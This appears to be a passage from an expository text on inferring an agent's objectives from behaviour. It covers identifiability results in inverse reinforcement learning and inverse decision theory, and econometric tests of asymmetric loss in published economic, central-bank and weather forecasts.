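An observer who can offer a person new bets, as Tsakas proposes, may be able to separate that person's beliefs from their stakes, but most observers can only watch. Machine-learning researchers study the general problem of inferring what an agent wants from watching what it does, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. Their most important result for forecasting is that an observer who assumes nothing about how rational the agent is can learn nothing about its objective from its behaviour.

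### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with some probability. A reward function R assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. Normally a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer starts with the policy and searches for the reward function.

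Forecasting is a one-step decision problem in which the state is the evidence, the action is the reported forecast, and the reward is the negative of the loss. Inferring a forecaster's loss function is therefore a special case of inferring a reward function.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching an optimal controller. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its modern form and described every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. A reward function does so if the agent could not, in any state, raise its expected total reward by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.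 Many reward functions usually meet this condition, and a reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes all actions equally good.

An engineer can use any of these reward functions to make a robot copy an expert driver, without knowing what the driver cares about. But someone who wants to know why a forecast leans one way needs the true objective, and so has to ask where the ambiguity comes from.

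### Changes that never affect behaviour

Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount in every state, does not change which policy is best. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 describe the same incentives on a different scale.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a less obvious change, now known as potential-based shaping. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the additions come to

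[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The agent receives a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving, with the loss enlarged just enough to offset discounting. However large the bonus, the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition to the reward, apart from rescaling, can change the best policy in some environment.

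*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by rescaling, shaping, and shifts of reward among possible next states that keep each action's expected reward the same. These differences are therefore harmless. Their counterpart for forecasts is the affine equivalence of the previous section, which leaves the cost ratio unchanged.

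### What more environments can reveal

Other ambiguities arise because the observer has seen the agent in only one setting. In Amin and Singh's main example, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x carries a reward, or that a second square, y, carries a smaller one and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x.

An experimenter can learn about the reward at y by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y, which is 4 steps away, instead of x, which is 11 steps away. If the discount factor γ is 0.8 and the agent keeps collecting the reward after it arrives, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of the reward at x.

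An experimenter with complete control over the environment can measure every reward this way. In Amin and Singh's method, the agent first chooses between pairs of states to identify the best and worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the state's reward is 70% of the way from the worst reward to the best. The experimenter can test all the states at once and halve the range in which each reward could lie each time, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the desired precision.

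Behaviour in a single environment can leave much of the reward function undetermined. Amin and Singh simulated grids of 100 squares in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. In more than a thousand attempts to infer the rewards from one maze, even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an agent that chooses partly at random, taking better actions more often but not always. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. The missing 10 are the long-run values of the states. Whatever values the observer assumes, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour. The observer therefore can't tell from one policy how much of an action's appeal comes from its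 immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to. A second discount factor, or a sufficiently different set of transition probabilities, changes that balance, so observing the agent under both conditions usually determines the reward function up to a constant.

Both results limit what the reward can depend on. Amin and Singh let it depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, a shaped reward has the same best policy as the original under any transition probabilities, so the experimenter would have to change the discount factor to tell them apart. More importantly, both results assume that the agent understands each new environment and acts well in it. If someone misreads the new maze and walks into a dead end, the experimenter would wrongly infer that they like dead ends.

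### When the agent may be irrational

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants. It describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and failings, including forgetfulness, short-sightedness and false beliefs. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

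They then make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every state. There is no more behaviour to see, so the observer only has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The theorem's second half is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition. Behaviour therefore puts no restriction on the reward function and hardly any on the planner. Observing the agent in new environments doesn't narrow the possibilities, because the observer can always extend the planner to reproduce whatever the agent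 does there. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

The ambiguity matters because compatible reward functions can make opposite actions optimal. Suppose a robot has to act for a person whose reward function it doesn't know. Its regret is the gap between the highest total reward it could have achieved and the total it did achieve. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the totals of its best and worst policies, and call that gap M. Whatever the robot does, its total under R lies between those two. If the person's reward function is R, the robot's regret is the distance from its total to the highest one. If it is −R, the regret is the distance to the lowest. These distances add up to M, so one of them is at least M/2. No policy can therefore guarantee a regret below half the maximum possible.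 Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity favours absurd explanations here, such as a planner that ignores its input. This matters because people usually discard absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a standard way to make Occam's razor precise, and consider three degenerate pairs.

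| Planner | Reward function | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | Wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always fails |

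Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function produces π, and the instruction to do so is short, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Adding only a few lines to a program for π turns it into any of the three degenerate pairs. All three are therefore close to the lowest complexity that a compatible pair can have.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would call correct is considerably more complex, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, it has to record that irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this conjecture qualitatively but don't prove it. The shortest program for human behaviour may well work by combining human values with human failings, but even then the correct pair would only be about as simple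 as π, and so would tie with the degenerate pairs.

The correct pair also has a mirror image. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The pair (−p, −R) describes someone who wants the opposite of what the original person wants, but whose mistakes in pursuing it produce exactly the same behaviour. Its program has only two extra minus signs, so even an observer who had found the correct pair could not use simplicity to justify choosing it over its opposite.

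This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the single character "0" and every rival is very long. Changing languages changes every program length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as the designer likes. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as negating a function or finding a maximum take little code, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". This leaves a gap in the argument, though an observer can't easily exploit it, because choosing a language that favours the correct pair requires knowing which pair is correct.

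Other measures of simplicity also fail to identify the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the three degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude them, but would allow other degenerate pairs that divide the complexity more evenly. It would also allow the mirror image of the correct pair, which divides the complexity almost the same way.

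### Decomposing a forecast

Several decompositions of this kind fit the forecaster from the previous section, who reports 50% when the evidence supports 10%. Beliefs belong to the planner, because a false belief can keep an agent from getting what it wants. Each row below produces identical reports, with odds nine times those the evidence supports.

| Planner | Objective |
|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, minimizes expected loss | Log loss, weighted 9 to 1 towards events that happen |
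| Believed odds nine times too high, minimizes expected loss | Ordinary log loss |
| Correct beliefs, maximizes expected loss | The negative of the weighted log loss |
| Multiplies the odds by nine whatever the objective | Anything at all |

Suppose an engineer builds an automatic warning system to act for a flood office that makes these reports, and gives the system accurate probabilities. Whether it should issue a warning on a day with a 20% chance of a flood depends on why the office reports as it does. If the office has correct beliefs and thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 1.8 for staying silent and 0.8 for warning, so the system should warn. If the office has inflated beliefs and thinks both mistakes are equally bad, the expected loss is 0.2 for staying silent and 0.8 for warning, so the system should stay silent. No record of the office's reports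 can show which explanation is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which a difference in beliefs hides a reversal of objectives. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand that loses only if Bob has four tens, and he has been betting very confidently. She can call or fold, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two objectives are opposites in this hand, but calling is rational under both.

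Seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards would help, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who interpret such behaviour already assume a great deal about each other. Reading her algorithm would also help. In one version she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while in the other she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But anyone reading it must be sure that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, which is much harder to check in a brain than in a short program.

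### Small errors in the model of the agent

Practical methods get around the impossibility result by assuming a planner. Some assume that the agent is perfectly rational, and others that it makes random mistakes, with serious ones less often. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what happens when the assumed planner, which they call a behavioural model, is slightly wrong. They measure the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the function ranks all policies correctly and 1 means that it ranks them in reverse.

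They found that if the agent's behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts, no standard model with random mistakes can guarantee an error below any threshold less than 1. This is because an agent with very weak preferences behaves almost at random. An agent with equally weak preferences in the opposite direction does too, so a tiny discrepancy in behaviour is enough to confuse the two.

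If the observer's discount factor is slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake. Shaping explains why. Suppose the agent's discount factor is γ₁ and the observer assumes γ₂. Adding γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward has no effect on its behaviour, so the observer's inference stays the same. But to an observer who uses γ₂, that addition is not pure shaping. It leaves behind a real reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), which becomes enormous if Φ is large enough. Using −Φ instead gives a reward that is almost exactly the opposite. The observer draws the same conclusion in both cases, so it must be badly wrong in at least one. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for an observer who is slightly wrong about the transition probabilities. (Being wrong about how random the agent's choices are does no such damage.)

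Researchers would struggle to avoid such mistakes with people, since published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. But these results are about guarantees and rely on unusual reward functions that a real agent may not have. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer who could rule out such functions in advance might do much better. Experimental results are also less severe. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested many models of human bias and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward but that improving the model reduces them, as reported in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

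The problem is also less severe for one-off forecasts. An office that warns when the evidence supports a 25% chance of a flood appears to have a cost ratio of 3. If its believed odds are 10% too high, its true cost ratio is about 2.7, so a small error about beliefs leads to a small error about costs. A single forecast also has no later steps, so there is no discount factor to get wrong. A forecaster who shades today's report to protect a reputation over many years does face later steps, and the more alarming results then apply.

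### Assuming more about the agent

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they can't be learned from observation alone, and hope that a small number would be enough to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour.

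Suppose the observer makes only the very weak assumption that agents tend to get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This rules out the strangest explanations, such as a forecaster who maximizes its own loss or a person who always does what they most wish to avoid. But it doesn't help separate the two explanations that matter most, because a forecaster with an asymmetric loss and one with inflated beliefs are both trying to do well by their own standards.

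Choosing between explanations of the same behaviour requires a stronger assumption, such as that experienced forecasters have sound beliefs, and the answer depends on which assumption is chosen. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's judgements of rationality are unsettled. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in a 1974 study of a well-known decision puzzle, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of them.

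Another approach is to learn the planner from data. If the observer knows an agent's objective in some tasks, they can learn from its behaviour there how it turns objectives into actions, then apply this to tasks where the objective is unknown. Announcing equal penalties to a forecaster, as in the first section, is a simple case. The observer could immediately detect a system that secretly sought the worst score, because under squared error it would report 100% for every event it thought less likely than not.

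The forecaster must also use the same planner in both kinds of task, in addition to adopting the announced objective. A forecaster who overestimates how often rivers flood may have accurate beliefs about dice, so an analyst who used dice for the practice rounds would wrongly attribute its flood forecasts to its loss function. Tasks with known objectives are informative only if they involve the same beliefs as the tasks with unknown objectives.

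Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether an algorithm could learn the planner in practice, instead of assuming a particular bias, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained an adjustable planner to imitate how the demonstrator turned rewards into behaviour. This could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the adjustable planner was only an approximation, and using it in place of an exact planner reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. They recommended a compromise between learning from data and using what psychologists already know about human biases.

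An observer who knows the agent's bias may learn more from an irrational agent than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues give an example in which two goals of different value lie near a dangerous hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whatever the goals are worth, so its behaviour doesn't reveal their values. An optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the goal it values more.

### Learning from uncertain decisions

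Inverse decision theory is a simpler relative of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and infers how they weigh the two kinds of mistake. Laidlaw and Russell showed that in this setting the observer can infer the person's threshold for saying yes from uncertain decisions, but learns nothing about it from clear-cut ones. Uncertain cases serve the same purpose as the gambles in Amin and Singh's experiment. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient with a 20% chance of a heart attack is choosing between two gambles, and a doctor who sees patients with different chances faces a series of different gambles without anyone having to design them.

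Uncertainty also allows for more realistic kinds of error. When the right answer is always obvious, a doctor who gets it wrong must be acting at random or making the same glaring mistake every time. When it isn't, the doctor may be overlooking a test result or giving it too much weight. Laidlaw and Russell can still recover the doctor's cost ratio in some of these cases, but they may need many more decisions to do it. By their formula, ten times the precision can take about a hundred times as many decisions if the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignores, compared with ten times as many if the observer does.

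They can do this because they assume a particular kind of error. They also consider the looser assumption that the decision-maker comes within some small margin of the lowest possible expected loss, and show that even unlimited data can't determine the cost ratio in that case. The ambiguity can still be modest. Suppose that flood probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 1, and that the office warns at 25%. If that threshold is exactly right for its costs, its cost ratio is 3 and its expected loss is about 0.094. If its expected loss may exceed the minimum by up to 0.005, its ideal threshold could be anywhere from 15% to 35%, and its cost ratio anywhere from about 1.9 to 5.7. The observer can still conclude that the office minds misses more than false alarms.

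That conclusion depends on knowing that the office is nearly optimal, which already rules out large belief errors. Laidlaw and Russell's proposed test for unfair treatment has the same limitation. They suggest estimating a separate cost ratio for each group, such as patients with and without insurance. Suppose a doctor treats insured patients when the evidence supports a 10% chance of a heart attack, but treats uninsured patients only at 20%. Inverse decision theory gives cost ratios of 9 and 4, which suggests that the doctor cares less about missing a heart attack in an uninsured patient. But a doctor who cares equally about both groups would behave the same way if they judged the odds for uninsured patients to be less than half of what the evidence supports.

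## Tests of asymmetric loss on published forecast records

Economic forecasters leave long public records, and economists have compared these with outcomes for more than half a century. Economists can't go back and offer those forecasters new bets, so to explain why forecasts err consistently in one direction, they have to assume something about either the forecasters' beliefs or their loss function. For decades, most economists assumed that the loss was symmetric and concluded from these errors that forecasters were irrational.

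### The standard test

The standard test goes back to Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz in 1969. The analyst fits a straight line to the forecasts and outcomes,

outcome = intercept + slope × forecast + error

and checks whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. A forecaster who minimizes squared error reports the mean, so outcomes should average 2% whenever the forecast is 2%. A companion test, the efficiency regression, checks whether anything the forecaster knew at the time, such as last quarter's error, predicts the next error.

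Both tests assume squared error, so a forecaster can fail them either by misusing the evidence or by having a different loss function. For example, the cautious forecaster of the first section reports about a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. Suppose half of all quarters are calm, with expected growth of 3% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and half are volatile, with expected growth of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The forecasts are then about 2.75% and 0.49%. The fitted line has an intercept of about 0.56 and a slope of about 0.89, so with enough data this forecaster fails on both counts without making a mistake.

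In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott and colleagues calculated this distortion for a squared-error penalty with weight α on underprediction and 1 − α on overprediction. The distortion in each coefficient of the efficiency regression equals 1 − 2α times the matching coefficient in a second regression, which predicts the absolute size of the errors from the same variables. A variable that predicts only how uncertain the next quarter is can therefore look like information about growth that the forecaster ignored. Elliott and colleagues recommend publishing both regressions so that readers can see how much an asymmetric penalty would matter.

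### Estimating the asymmetry

Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, proposed estimating the asymmetry from the forecasts themselves. They define the error e as the outcome minus the forecast and assume that the loss is

α|e|ᵖ if the forecast is too low, and (1 − α)|e|ᵖ if it is too high

The analyst chooses p in advance. With p = 1 the penalty rises linearly with the size of the error on each side of zero, and with p = 2 it rises with the square of the error. The loss is symmetric when α is 0.5. When α is 0.4, the penalty for an overprediction is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times the penalty for an underprediction of the same size.

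With p = 2, raising a forecast slightly adds to the loss in proportion to (1 − α)|e| if the forecast was too high, and reduces it in proportion to α|e| if it was too low. At the best forecast the two effects balance on average:

(1 − α) × total error from overpredictions = α × total error from underpredictions

where "total error" means the sum of the absolute errors. Rearranging, α is the share of all absolute error that comes from overpredictions. (With p = 1, it is simply the share of forecasts that were too high.)

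The theory is testable because the same balance has to hold within any group of quarters that the forecaster could have recognized in advance. If it didn't, the forecaster could have reduced the expected loss by shifting the forecasts for that group.

Suppose a forecaster can tell calm quarters from volatile ones. Absolute errors total 10 units in the calm quarters, 4 of them from overpredictions, and 30 units in the volatile quarters, 12 of them from overpredictions. Both groups imply an α of 0.4, so a single penalty explains the whole record. Now suppose overpredictions made up 21 of the 30 units in the volatile quarters. That group would imply an α of 0.7, while the calm quarters would still imply 0.4. The pooled figure, 25 out of 40, is about 0.63 and fits neither group. Either the forecaster misjudged at least one kind of quarter, or the penalty differed between the two kinds.

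With real data, the shares will differ a little by chance. The formal test, the J-test, finds the α that comes closest to balancing every information variable, then adds up the remaining discrepancies, scaled by how much they would vary by chance. If one α fits all the variables, this total follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are variables. The test needs at least two variables, because some α always fits a single variable exactly.

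The table shows this for four forecasters from the first section, all of whom report 1.75 when the evidence supports a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The α values are what the squared version of the loss would imply with unlimited data.

| Forecaster | α when standard deviation is 1 | α when standard deviation is 2 | J-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound belief, overprediction costs 1.5 times as much | 0.35 | 0.35 | Passes |
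| Symmetric loss, belief error that grows with uncertainty | 0.35 | 0.35 | Passes |
| Symmetric loss, fixed belief error | 0.35 | 0.42 | Fails |
| Sound belief, linex loss | 0.35 | 0.22 | Fails |

One of the forecasters who pass the J-test has a false belief, and one of those who fail has sound beliefs but a penalty outside the assumed family. The test can detect a false belief only if its effect on the forecasts differs from that of any constant α.

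Even those can be hard to detect. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap between 0.35 and 0.42 would take roughly 500 calm quarters and 500 volatile ones, or about 250 years of data, to reach two standard errors.

The estimated size of the asymmetry also depends on the choice of p. The cautious forecaster's penalties are in the ratio 1.5 to 1, but an α of 0.35 implies a ratio of about 1.9 to 1. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2019) uses almost the same example and notes that the two descriptions are equally valid as long as the forecaster's distributions are all normal.

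### Deficits and growth

Elliott and colleagues first applied the method to forecasts of government budget deficits in the G7 countries by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). There was good reason to suspect asymmetric loss, since Artis and Marcellino had studied the same forecasts and suggested that political pressure might lead to some errors being penalized more heavily than others. According to the discussion-paper version, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, allowing for asymmetric loss can significantly change whether the forecasts look rational.

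The IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States predicted too large a deficit in 15 or 17 years out of 20. Under the straight-line penalty, this implies an α of 0.25 or below, as if the forecaster gave an unexpectedly large deficit at least three times as much weight as an unexpectedly small one. The forecasts for Canada leaned the other way, and those for France showed no lean. Elliott and colleagues rejected rationality at the 5% level in 36 tests when they assumed symmetric loss, but in only seven when they let α vary. Under the squared penalty, rejections similarly fell from 40 to seven.

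The records were short, with about 20 yearly forecasts for each country. Lieli and colleagues also showed, using the French deficit forecasts, that the conclusion depends on measuring errors in plain percentages of national income.

The larger study used the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Participants give quarterly forecasts anonymously, and the survey does not tell them what loss to minimize. Elliott and colleagues took forecasts of growth in nominal US output, which combines real growth and inflation, from the 108 people who had taken part in at least 20 quarters since 1968. Of these, 90 underpredicted growth on average, and the mean error across all 108 was 0.6 percentage points at an annual rate. Of the 108 forecasters, 29 failed the Mincer-Zarnowitz test at the 5% level, when about five would fail by chance.

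Elliott and colleagues then ran the J-test with seven sets of information variables, built from past errors, outcomes and forecasts. When they imposed symmetric loss, between 19 and 56 forecasters failed at the 5% level, depending on the set. The number fell close to what chance would produce when they left α free, to seven and five in two of the sets. The main exception was a set that included the latest change in the forecaster's own forecast, where there was somewhat more evidence that forecasters had neglected information.

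Most estimates of α lay between 0.3 and 0.5. Elliott and colleagues emphasize that this asymmetry is modest, since a forecaster would have to mind overprediction only about one and a half times as much as underprediction to produce the observed bias. They contrast this with a puzzle in finance, where economists can explain the historical returns on shares only by assuming that investors are implausibly afraid of risk.

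But slight pessimism that grew with uncertainty would explain the bias just as well. The count of 90 out of 108 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters were predicting the same economy, and a run of unexpectedly high inflation would push all their errors in the same direction.

Comparing forecasters by employer offers some independent evidence about their motives. Academics have less obvious reason to shade a forecast than economists at manufacturing firms, which can be left with unsold stock if they overestimate demand. Elliott and colleagues made this comparison using the twice-yearly Livingston survey, which records each forecaster's affiliation.

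| Employer | Forecasters | Spread of α estimates | Fail test of rationality and symmetric loss at 10% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 6 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Industry | 12 | 0.132 | 1 |
| Bank | 15 | 0.162 | 6 |

The academics' estimates were also closer to 0.5. This is roughly what one would expect if penalties caused the bias, but the banks stood out, and Elliott and colleagues had found it hard to predict which way bankers would lean. Some of these forecasters had as few as ten forecasts on record, and academics might differ from bankers in how they interpret evidence as well as in the penalties they face.

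Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied the same test to oil price forecasts. They found asymmetric loss there too, but allowing for it did not necessarily make the forecasts look rational.

### Hidden errors and weak tests

A forecaster can have both a false belief and an asymmetric loss, and their effects can cancel. Suppose the evidence supports growth of 2%, but an optimistic forecaster believes 2.25%. If this forecaster also minds overprediction 1.5 times as much as underprediction, they will report 2%. Their errors average zero, so the standard test finds no bias, and the flexible method gives an α of 0.5. The record looks like that of a well-informed forecaster with symmetric loss.

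Elliott and colleagues calculated how often asymmetric loss could make the standard test give the wrong result, using error sizes that matched the survey. A bias as large as 3.5 standard errors can be virtually undetectable if the loss is asymmetric enough in the opposite direction. A fully rational forecaster with strongly asymmetric loss can have a 90% chance of failing the test.

Individual records are also short. With 20 independent quarters, the standard error of α is about 0.13, so a forecaster with a true α of 0.4 would usually be indistinguishable from one with symmetric loss. Elliott and colleagues warn that their test has little power in samples of this size. If almost no forecasters fail the test once α is free, they may be rational, or their records may be too short for the test to detect irrationality.

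Adding information variables may help, but the analyst has to choose them well, and six candidates give 63 possible combinations. A variable that adds nothing makes the estimate noisier, and one that contains something the forecaster could not have known makes it look as if the forecaster ignored available information, even when the forecast was sound.

*Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* describes a procedure that automatically chooses which variables to use in estimating α. The analyst labels a few variables as trusted, such as a constant and the last outcome, and the rest as doubtful. The procedure keeps a doubtful variable if it is consistent with the α implied by the trusted ones and makes the estimate more precise. In a simulation with 30 variables, 200 periods and a true α of 0.5, the average estimate was 0.27 with every variable included and 0.50 with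 the selection procedure. With 2,000 periods and strong signals, the procedure picked exactly the right variables about 96% of the time.

Lee and Wang, who designed the procedure, applied it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They found values of α close to 0.5 for real output and prices, but clearly different from 0.5 for consumption and investment, with heavier penalties for overprediction. The method sharpens the estimate of α, but it may do so partly by discarding evidence of belief errors. A variable fails the agreement check if the forecaster could not have known it, but also if the forecaster knew it and misread it. In the second case, the disagreement is evidence of a belief error, and an analyst can keep that evidence only by checking separately what the forecaster knew and when.

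### Targets that change with the forecast

A forecaster's objective may also change over time. *Testing forecast optimality under unknown loss*, by Patton and Timmermann, examined the US Federal Reserve's growth forecasts. They rejected rationality when they assumed the Fed's loss depended only on the size and direction of its error. But the forecasts were consistent with rationality if overpredicting growth caused a larger loss than underpredicting it, especially when growth was low.

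A central bank might have such a loss because missing a recession is embarrassing and expensive. But an analyst who lets the penalty vary with the state of the economy can excuse many more errors than one who holds it fixed. In the worked example above, implied values of 0.4 in calm quarters and 0.7 in volatile ones would no longer be evidence against the forecaster.

Schmidt and colleagues estimate the forecaster's target, meaning the feature of the forecaster's distribution that the forecast represents, such as the median or the 60th percentile. They prefer this to estimating a loss function because many different losses lead to the same forecast. They let the target vary with the forecast itself, which the forecaster knows.

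Schmidt and colleagues tested this on the Fed's internal growth forecasts, from the Greenbook, for 176 quarters between 1969 and 2012. The forecasts made at the end of the previous quarter fitted a constant target at about the 59th percentile. Those made around the middle of that quarter did not quite fit any constant target (p = 0.05), but they fitted well when the target could vary with the forecast. By Schmidt and colleagues' formula, a forecast of no growth represents about the 46th percentile, and a forecast of 4% about the 63rd.

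So the Fed's staff seem to have overstated growth when they expected a boom. The evidence that they were cautious about recessions, which was central to Patton and Timmermann's account, was inconclusive here. The Fed's costs of being wrong presumably didn't change much in the few weeks between the two sets of forecasts, so if the difference between them is real, it would be hard to explain by preferences alone. (The two p-values, 0.05 and 0.29, are not far enough apart to be sure that it is.)

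Schmidt and colleagues found a stronger pattern in six years of daily rainfall forecasts for London from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Here they used the target that corresponds to the squared penalty, so its level is again the share of absolute error that comes from overprediction. They overwhelmingly rejected a constant level. By their formula, the share rose from about 42% when the forecast was 1 millimetre of rain to about 70% when it was 10 millimetres.

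A physical simulation running on a supercomputer produces these forecasts, so no person deliberately exaggerates individual forecasts. The preferences of the experts who tune the system may have influenced it, or the simulation may put too much water in its storms. The statistical fit is the same in both cases. Schmidt and colleagues suggest one explanation of each kind for the exaggeration they found in both records. The first is that the public judges forecasters mainly on extreme events, which gives forecasters an incentive to overstate. The second is psychologists' finding that people tend to be overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones.

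The choice of information variables matters even more when the target moves, because a flexible target can fit almost anything that the variables don't rule out. In one of Schmidt and colleagues' simulations, the true target moved in cycles, but the analyst assumed that it followed a steady trend. With 250 periods, the test detected the mistake 97% of the time if the information variables included the forecast. Without the forecast, the detection rate was 10%, which is how often a test at the 10% level rejects a correct assumption by chance.

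### Forecasts that change the outcome

The Fed's inflation forecasts raise a different problem, because the sign of their bias has changed over time. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, found long periods of bias when they tracked the average error over successive ten-year windows ending between 1980 and 2019. The Mincer-Zarnowitz slope was close to 1 for much of the 1980s and 1990s, fell significantly below zero by the mid-2000s, and ended up indistinguishable from zero.

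Fitting a single α to such a record may average away the asymmetry. If α were 0.3 in one half of the period and 0.7 in the other, and the errors were equally large in both, the estimate for the whole period would be 0.5. Comparing the two halves would reveal the change, but it could have come from a new error in the staff's beliefs or from a reversal of their penalties.

In Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, a forecaster who has accurate beliefs about the economy and minimizes squared error can still produce biased forecasts. The Fed sets interest rates partly based on its staff's forecasts, and interest rates affect inflation. A forecast further from the inflation target leads to a larger policy reaction, but the forecaster isn't sure how large, which makes inflation harder to predict. The forecaster can limit that uncertainty by keeping the forecast closer to the target, and accepts some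 bias in exchange.

If policymakers also interpret the forecasts correctly, the average error is

½ × (1 − √(1 − 4τ²)) × (inflation without any reaction − target)

where τ is the standard deviation of the strength of the reaction. Suppose that the target is 2%, that inflation would be 4% if the policymaker did nothing, and that the policymaker removes half of the gap on average, with a τ of 0.4. Inflation then averages 3%, but the best forecast is 2.6%. If inflation would have been 0% instead, it averages 1% and the best forecast is 1.4%. The forecaster underpredicts when inflation is heading above the target and overpredicts when it is heading below, without minding either error more than the other.

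The bias arises only if the policymaker reacts to the forecast and the forecaster is unsure how. A forecaster who knew exactly how the policymaker would react could allow for it in full, which would remove the bias. There would also be no bias if the policymaker ignored the forecast, however erratic the policy.

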